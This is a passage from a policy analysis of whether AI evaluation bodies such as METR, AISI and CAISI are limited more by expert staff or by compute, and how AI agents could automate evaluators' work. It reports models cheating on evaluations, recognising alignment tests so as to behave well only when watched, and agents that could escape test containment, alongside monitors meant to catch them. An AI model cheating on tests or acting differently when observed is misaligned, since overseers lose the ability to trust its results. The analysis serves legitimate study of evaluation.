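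The shortage of long tasks makes the estimates imprecise. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of around 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

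More compute wouldn't correct a mistaken estimate of how long a task takes people. If a model completes a task half the time, six runs give a success rate with a standard error of about 20 percentage points, and 24 runs cut that to about 10. But if the task takes people 20 hours and METR has recorded it as 10, the extra runs make the success rate more precise while the model is still measured against the wrong task length.

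ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried to measure how much the models' time horizons depend on METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. METR averages the times of successful attempts and treats the average as exact, although some tasks had few attempts and others had no successful ones. Taking account of failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people's times typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 12-hour horizon could then be from about 5 to 28 hours.

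In the same analysis, the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version. So METR can say with some confidence how fast models are improving, but it can say much less about whether a particular model can do a week's work, which matters more to a government deciding whether to restrict that model.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the old ones, though it describes these longer times as estimates. The update therefore helps with the shortage of long tasks, but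 estimated times are less reliable than measured ones.

Measuring the missing times would not cost much. Suppose METR wanted three people to complete each of the 26 long tasks that had no measured time in January, and the tasks averaged 16 hours. The work would take 1,248 hours and cost $62,400 at $50 an hour. Even if half of all attempts failed and took just as long, the total would be about $125,000.

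Longer tasks are harder to staff than to pay for. One person working on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, but Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to take on several weeks of work, since many would have to quit their jobs. Ten such tasks with three people each would cost $240,000, about a third of 1% of the $71 million METR announced in August, but METR would have to find 30 people who could each spare a month.

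Better pay might attract some of these experts. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that METR gives little weight to how reliably people completed its tasks, reasoning that participants had poor incentives to finish the long ones. Tripling the pay to $150 an hour would raise the cost of the 30 attempts, each a month long, to $720,000, which is only about 1% of METR's new funding. Some of the shortage may therefore come from how much METR chooses to pay.

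Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR says it contracts skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This addresses their ability but not how few there were or how METR found them, and a broader sample would require even more people.

Some researchers would rather replace human time as the yardstick. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that human time is getting hard to measure as tasks lengthen, and suggests tracking the combined cost of the people and AI needed to complete a task. This would suit month-long projects that nobody does without AI any more. People would still have to do the projects, though perhaps in fewer hours.

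Programs often can't score the tasks people care about most. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that tests with automatic scoring make AI look much more capable than it is at messy real work. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Naam is mainly criticizing forecasts, but the point also applies to public testing. If a more realistic test needs a specialist to spend two hours judging each run, 1,000 runs take 2,000 hours, more than one person's working year.

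### The case for compute

The amount of compute used in a test can change the result substantially. In March 2026, AISI researchers reported on seven models' attempts to attack two simulated computer networks. Raising the budget for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Even a highly skilled evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated what an attacker with a bigger budget could do.

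That is strong evidence that small token budgets give misleading answers, but weaker evidence that governments can't afford large ones. At an assumed average price of $2 per million tokens, each attempt would cost $20 with the smaller budget and $200 with the larger one. A hundred attempts with the larger budget would cost $20,000, about a tenth of a CAISI evaluator's top salary.

The cost grows quickly because performance in the AISI tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each further gain of the same size needs about ten times as many tokens. At the same assumed price, a hundred attempts would cost $200,000 with a billion tokens each and $2 million with ten billion. In the two-input example, compute would become the binding constraint just above a billion tokens per attempt.

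Someone still has to decide how much compute a test should use. The right budget depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent, since a criminal gang might spend $2,000 on an attack and a government $2 million. Choosing that attacker is part of defining the threat, and a body that hasn't done so could use any amount of compute and still not know what the result means.

In METR's test with the $10,000 budget, compute was expensive and the human evidence was thin. One run for each of the six models would cost up to $60,000, and the six runs per task that METR uses for time horizons would cost up to $360,000. METR based its human comparison on interviews with two leading contributors to the project and an AI model's own estimates. The resulting estimate was about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, worth roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. The Decoder reports that METR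 considers the figure very uncertain. Careful checking showed that two models' apparent gains were random noise. More runs would have helped with the noise, but only more people could improve the human comparison.

An evaluator who uses AI heavily could cost a government more in compute than in salary. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 220 working days that is $528,000, or 2.7 times CAISI's top advertised salary. Thirty evaluators working the same way would use $15.8 million of compute a year, more than CAISI's entire appropriation. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than its list price, but a government would probably have to pay close to the list price.

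OpenAI also asked its research staff what they would give up to keep these agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If the two answers represent equal losses, losing 10% of a team's compute would hurt about as much as losing 13% of its people, so staff valued a given share of compute more than the same share of headcount. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two. But only 101 people answered, according to iXBT, and they mostly work on building models. A team that trains frontier models needs far more compute per person than a team that reads transcripts.

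#### Free credits

METR doesn't accept payment from labs for its evaluations, but it does use free computing credits from them. The credits make runs cheap for METR, which is one reason its managers complain about recruitment and not about compute. They also make METR dependent on the labs. If a lab disliked a report and stopped providing credits, METR would get fewer runs on that lab's models than on a rival's, even if the lab hadn't forbidden any.

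METR could probably pay for the compute for ordinary tests itself, but it may depend on the credits for expensive ones. If the $71 million has to last three years, it provides about $23.7 million a year. Thirty-five staff at the middle of the pay range for evaluation work would cost $13.8 million, leaving $9.9 million for everything else. At 1.5 person-years per evaluation, they could complete about 23 a year. Compute for these would cost $3.5 million at $150,000 each, but $11.7 million at $500,000 each, which is more than METR would have left.

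A public body that took such credits would have the same problem and less excuse for it. Paying list price for the models it tests would cost a government more, but it would remove one way for a lab to pressure its testers. The lab could still refuse access altogether.

### Access, time and authority

Some people would say that access to models is a more important constraint than either labour or compute. An evaluator with unlimited compute can't test a model that the lab won't share. Neither higher salaries nor more compute would have helped AISI if OpenAI and Anthropic had withheld their new models in autumn 2026, as the White House reportedly asked them to.

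Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, a total of 44 weeks of work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says they had access to data on training and compute, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

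Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic of rapid AI-driven progress complained that the report was "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Sending eight researchers instead of four might have narrowed METR's estimate, but outsiders would still have had to take the result on trust.

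Evaluators sometimes get broader access to models. METR's progress report for March to June 2026 says the organisation had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first report on risks inside the labs. But Mother Jones points out that companies grant such access at their own discretion.

The time before a model's release can also limit evaluation. METR needs at least one to two weeks to estimate a time horizon, so a lab that shares a model five days before launch won't get an estimate in time. More compute would save little time, since the runs already take only about a day. More staff would help with some stages. If 100 of 1,000 runs need checking and two reviewers each spend half an hour on every one, the reading takes 100 hours in total. Two people would need over a week for that, but ten would need less than two days. Elicitation is harder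 to divide, because each attempt depends on the results of the last one.

METR's tracker still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3 after its 8 May update. METR attributes such gaps to its "limited capacity" but doesn't say what it lacks. Anyone could pay to use all three models, so the most likely shortages are staff time and tasks hard enough to test them.

Legal authority affects what happens after a test more than how many tests a body completes. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's restricted model days before the government took it offline, but that its findings had little influence on the decision. CAISI already had the people, the compute and the model. More authority would have made its evaluation more useful, though no more accurate.

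Authority helps testing when it includes a right of access. The AI Office's new powers should ease its shortage of models to test, but its shortage of testers will become more obvious. AISI and CAISI depend on the labs' consent, so their testing is limited by access when a lab refuses and by people or compute when it agrees. Labs have mostly agreed so far, judging by the more than 30 models AISI has tested and CAISI's more than 40 evaluations.

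### Which tests run short of what

Question-based tests need very little compute. Scale ran DualChem's 600 questions on roughly 30 models, producing about 18,000 answers. Even at an assumed ten cents each, these would cost about $1,800, less than two weeks of a chemist's salary. The scarce input is the chemist who writes the questions and knows whether a correct answer would help someone do harm. The same is true of attempts to get past a chatbot's safeguards, because sending thousands of automated prompts takes little compute once someone has worked out what to send.

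A shortage of either expert labour or compute can limit long tests of agents. A body that has already built a good set of tasks can get much more out of them by paying for longer runs, as AISI did, but one that hasn't will first need engineers to build them.

**Scarcest input by type of test**

| Test | Scarcest input | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on dangerous subjects | Subject experts | Answers cost cents; good questions take months |
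| Attacks on a chatbot's safeguards | People skilled at elicitation | Ideas matter more than the number of prompts |
| Short agent tasks | Engineers and transcript readers | Runs take about a day |
| Long cyber attacks by agents | Compute, once the tasks exist | Results keep improving with larger budgets |
| Comparison with weeks of human work | People to provide baselines | Few professionals can spare a month |
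| Large open-weight models | Servers, then engineers | Anyone can download the model, but it needs hosting |
| Reviews of a lab's internal practices | Access | The lab controls the evidence |

By the same reasoning, the scarcer resource differs among the four institutions. For METR it is expert labour, as long as the labs keep supplying credits and access.

CAISI is the most likely to run short of compute. Thirty evaluators on its top advertised salary would cost $5.9 million, leaving $4.1 million of its appropriation before it pays for pensions and offices. If compute costs $150,000 per evaluation, that would pay for 27 evaluations a year, more than the 20 its staff could complete. At $500,000, it would pay for only eight. Borrowed computing could help, and Transformer notes that the Energy Department, which some lawmakers have considered as a new home for CAISI, has a supercomputing agreement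 with AI companies. But even at $150,000 per evaluation, CAISI's spare money would cover little more than the compute for its existing staff, so it needs a larger budget before it can do much about a shortage of either staff or compute.

AISI has far more room in its budget. As a rough estimate, 100 technical staff at £110,000 would cost about £14.4 million with pensions and employer taxes. If it has another 150 staff at £85,000 each including those costs, its wage bill is about £27 million, or 45% of its planned budget for 2026/27. The other £33 million has to cover compute, research grants, contractors and offices. AISI has also advertised priority access to national computing resources worth over £1.5 billion, but that is the value of machines it shares with other researchers, so it can't spend that money on a lab's closed models.

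Suppose £10 million ($13.3 million) of the £33 million goes on compute. If all 100 technical staff ran evaluations, they could complete about 67 a year, and compute would be the tighter limit only if each evaluation used more than $200,000 of it. The real threshold is probably higher, since many of the staff do other research. AISI can therefore afford most of the tests its staff have time for, except the longest ones. Its weakest point is access, to which it has no legal right.

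The AI Office has the legal right to access but perhaps only a little over 20 people who could run a test themselves. At 1.5 person-years per evaluation, they could complete about 13 a year if they did nothing else, and some of them will have to read companies' safety documents and answer the companies' lawyers. The Office's access to compute is less clear. The EU has a share in several large supercomputers, which could run open-weight models, but the Office would need money or free usage to test a closed model at length. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents takes both deep technical expertise and costly investment, and that governments currently struggle to provide either. Thirteen evaluations at $150,000 each would require about $2 million of compute a year, which the European Commission could find much faster than another 20 evaluators.

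## Can AI systems do the evaluators' work?

AI systems can already do part of an evaluator's job, mainly running tests, writing code and sorting transcripts. They are much worse at inventing useful tests, and people still have to decide what a result means. Each task that moves from a person to a model also adds to compute costs, so a body that automates because it lacks staff can run short of compute.

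The earlier example of a body with 30 evaluators and $5 million for compute shows how this could happen. Without AI agents, it completed 20 evaluations a year, each taking 1.5 years of one person's work. If agents cut that to one year (220 working days), the staff would have time for 30 evaluations, but the agents would use some of the compute budget.

**Evaluations a year if agents save a third of the human work (illustration)**

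| Agent costs per evaluator per day | Compute per evaluation, including agents | Staff allow | Compute allows | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | $150,000 | 20 | 33 | 20 |
| $75 | $166,500 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| $240 | $202,800 | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| $450 | $249,000 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| $2,400 | $678,000 | 30 | 7 | 7 |

The last row uses the daily spending of OpenAI's median researcher in October, at list prices. OpenAI says researchers at the 90th percentile spent $23,000 a day. Evaluators would probably spend less, since they don't train models. But if they spent more than about $450 a day, this body would complete fewer evaluations than it would without agents. If it could move money from salaries to compute, agents would be worth up to about $680 a day, because half a year of an evaluator's time costs $150,000.

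### What agents already do

Ordinary software has run tests for years. In AISI's anthrax test, for example, an algorithm sent thousands of prompts. AI agents can also write the code, start the runs and fix some of the failures. No public body seems to have published how much time this saves its evaluators. The best figures come from OpenAI's own research, which includes a lot of similar work.

**How often OpenAI's agents succeed, and the nearest work in evaluation**

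| Work at OpenAI | Success rate | Nearest work for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Watching test runs for failures |
| Communication | 69% | Drafting reports |
| Analysis | 58% | A first look at the results |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | Maintaining the software that runs tests |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Setting up and starting test runs |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | Building tasks |
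| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% | Hosting open-weight models |

These are OpenAI's estimates for its own products. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. But TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

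Whether an agent is worth using depends on how long its work takes to check. If a job takes a person h hours, checking the agent's attempt takes c hours and the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected human time is c + (1 − p)h, assuming the person redoes every failed job from scratch. Suppose a three-hour job needs half an hour of checking. At a 79% success rate, the person spends 1.1 hours on it on average, a saving of 62%. At 29%, the rate for building evaluation environments, the saving is only 12%. If checking takes an hour and a half, using the agent with the 29% success rate takes longer than doing the job without it.

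A randomised pilot gives a cleaner measure of time saved. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Some used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and others its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two AI models, so it can't show how much time either saves compared with working without AI. The Decoder reports that in some of METR's earlier work, people with AI did worse than people without it.

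Even a large speedup in one part of an evaluation reduces the total work only modestly. If coding takes up 40% of an evaluation and becomes 1.8 times as fast, the total falls by 18%, from 1.5 person-years to 1.23. The 30 evaluators could then complete 24 evaluations a year instead of 20, before counting the cost of the agents.

Staff impressions are a poor substitute for measurements like these. Infobae reported that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. That is far more than the change METR found in the company's pace of progress, which nearly doubled. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

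#### Screening transcripts

AI may save evaluators the most time on reading transcripts. Suppose a model screens 1,000 transcripts, 50 of which involve cheating. If it catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 4% of the honest runs, people have to read 83 transcripts instead of 1,000. At one person-hour each, that saves over 900 hours. The model would miss five cases of cheating, which may be too many if all five are on the few long tasks that determine the result.

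AI agents can also check the tests. METR's *Notes* describes a November 2026 project in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used agents to examine 55 evaluations, of which 36 measured what models can do and 19 measured alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave well only because it is being tested. Automation could make this worse if it produced thousands of scenarios that all look artificial in the same way.

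### Tests designed by AI

METR has given models the harder job of designing evaluations. Its staff scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article on the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

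The two findings are hard to reconcile. The standard for competence may be lower than the standard for usefulness, so a design could pass as competent even if METR wouldn't want to run it. If so, the trend is at least as important as the zero result. If models improve as much again in the next year, some of their designs may well be worth using.

The news account also doesn't give the number of designs, and without it a zero means little. If staff scored 20, the true share of useful designs could still be as high as 14%, and if they scored 100, about 3%. Even 3% might be worth having, because a model can produce designs cheaply. But if an expert needed an hour to judge each one, finding each useful design would take about 33 hours of expert time. It would also help to know, for comparison, how often METR's staff find a colleague's first draft useful.

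Other research also shows agents doing better at carrying out work than at having good ideas. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes case studies in which agents did the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results.

METR had AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder, METR calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which an AI agent gets more improvement for the money than a person does. For the models tested, it was between $0 and $3,300. At METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. The project's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that most were minor adjustments to settings. METR hadn't tested the newest models, which may do better.

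### Why success on checkable tasks may not carry over

Labs train models to write code and solve maths problems by letting them try many times and rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but notes that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

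No one can check the choice of which danger to test next against a known correct answer. An evaluator who chooses badly may find out a year later, when a model does something harmful that no test covered, or may never find out. Lee points out that in real workplaces people may not agree on whether a finished task was done well. METR has acknowledged that its time-horizon tasks are limited in this respect. In a passage that Witkin quotes, it explains that scoring tasks automatically tends to make them less open-ended and less dependent on value judgments.

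Interpreting a result raises the same difficulty. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating. Suppose a model makes 60 attempts, of which 20 succeed without cheating, 20 fail and 20 involve cheating. Its success rate is 33% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 50% if they discard those runs and 67% if they count them as successes. A computer can calculate all three rates, but someone has to decide which one answers the government's question.

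Experts can disagree even when they have all the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A model trained on problems with one right answer has had little practice interpreting such evidence. METR has also had models score philosophical arguments, which is a rough test of similar judgment, and they did worse than people.

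Some users are more impressed. *AI #196*, a newsletter by thezvi, quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Google's newest Gemini models unbeatable at running an experiment and presenting a useful analysis. She said they picked out valuable points and suggested ideas she hadn't thought of. Evaluators need that kind of help, but Piper already knew what her experiment was for and could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

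### When a lab's model tests the lab's models

The most capable assistants come from the labs that governments are testing. If AISI used one Anthropic model to read another's transcripts, the two might share blind spots because they had similar training. The first model might also rate answers more highly when they resemble its own. Some tests check whether a model misleads the people overseeing it, and a second model from the same lab could have the same fault.

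Using a closed model also means sending private test questions outside the government. The lab could raise its prices, or its safeguards could block legitimate testing. The newsletter relays an account by Sy Campos, whose co-founder asked an AI agent about reproducing an old software vulnerability to test a security product. Content filters stopped the agent. Evaluators testing for cyber or biological dangers would routinely ask similar questions.

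Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, examines six ways of governing AI, including AISI's tests. He argues that publishing more information works when the obstacle is a trade secret, but loses its effectiveness when an AI system can game its own evaluation or is itself part of the governing process. Rost made all the study's ratings alone, and he accepts that weak institutions could explain the pattern as well as capable AI could. Still, his argument applies directly to a model that scores its own lab's models, because outsiders couldn't tell from the published scores whether the scorer was reliable.

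Human evaluators aren't fully independent of the labs either. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5, according to METR (2026), and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the summary for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mother Jones considers METR's arrangement with Anthropic far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. A public body that already relies on a lab for access would become more dependent if it also relied on the lab's model for its conclusions.

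Using a rival lab's model as a second reader is a cheap check. If each reader misses 10% of serious problems and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But models from different labs learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. If each misses half the problems the other misses, 5% get past both. A rival's model might be too harsh, but people would notice because they read whatever it flags. Excessive leniency is harder to spot because nobody reads the transcripts the model passes.

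A body can measure a model's leniency by planting transcripts known to contain cheating. If the model catches 45 out of 50, its true detection rate is probably between 78% and 97%. The planted cases have to resemble new kinds of cheating, or the test will overstate how well the model detects them.

People should also read some of the transcripts that the model passes, but a small random sample can be falsely reassuring. In the screening example, the model would pass 917 transcripts, five of which contain cheating it missed. Someone who read 100 at random would have a 44% chance of finding at least one of the five, and reading 300 would raise that to 86%. It makes more sense to read every apparent success on the longest tasks, where a single mistake changes the result most, and then a random sample of the rest.

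Running an open-weight model on the government's own servers would keep the questions private, and no lab could withdraw the model. It may be less capable than the models under test, but that might not matter much for sorting transcripts.

### Who would still be needed

A heavily automated team would still need people to choose which dangers to test for and subject experts to judge the models' answers. It would also need engineers to keep AI agents contained, perhaps more of them than a less automated team, since the agents running the tests could escape too. METR's staff have built a monitor that checks each action an agent takes during a test and can block it, but they also list the claims that must be true for the monitor to work. A person would still have to sign the report and answer a minister's questions about it.

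Automation probably makes the most senior people more valuable, at least for now. Suppose six of the 30 evaluators choose the tests and judge the results, which takes 0.3 years of work per evaluation, while the other 24 do the remaining 1.2 years. Each group has time for 20 evaluations a year. If agents halve the second group's work, those 24 people could support 40 evaluations, but the six senior people could still do only 20. Hiring one more senior evaluator would then add about three evaluations a year, if the body could pay for the compute, while hiring another junior one would add none.

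OpenAI's staffing loosely fits this. The time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers, while its agents were taking on more of the research. Some of that growth was a response to the Hugging Face attack, so the increase doesn't show that automation raised the demand for people.

Senior staff may not keep their advantage. At present the same people design tests and judge whether they are good. If models go from borderline to good at designing evaluations, a government body will need fewer people who can invent a test and more who can recognise a good one.

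Automation could also cut off the supply of senior evaluators. People learn to judge results largely by building tasks and reading transcripts, which are among the jobs agents are taking over. A body that gives all this work to models will save money for a few years but then have no trained staff to promote. Reading transcripts a model has passed would be good training for new staff, as long as an experienced evaluator reads some of the same ones and compares judgments with them.
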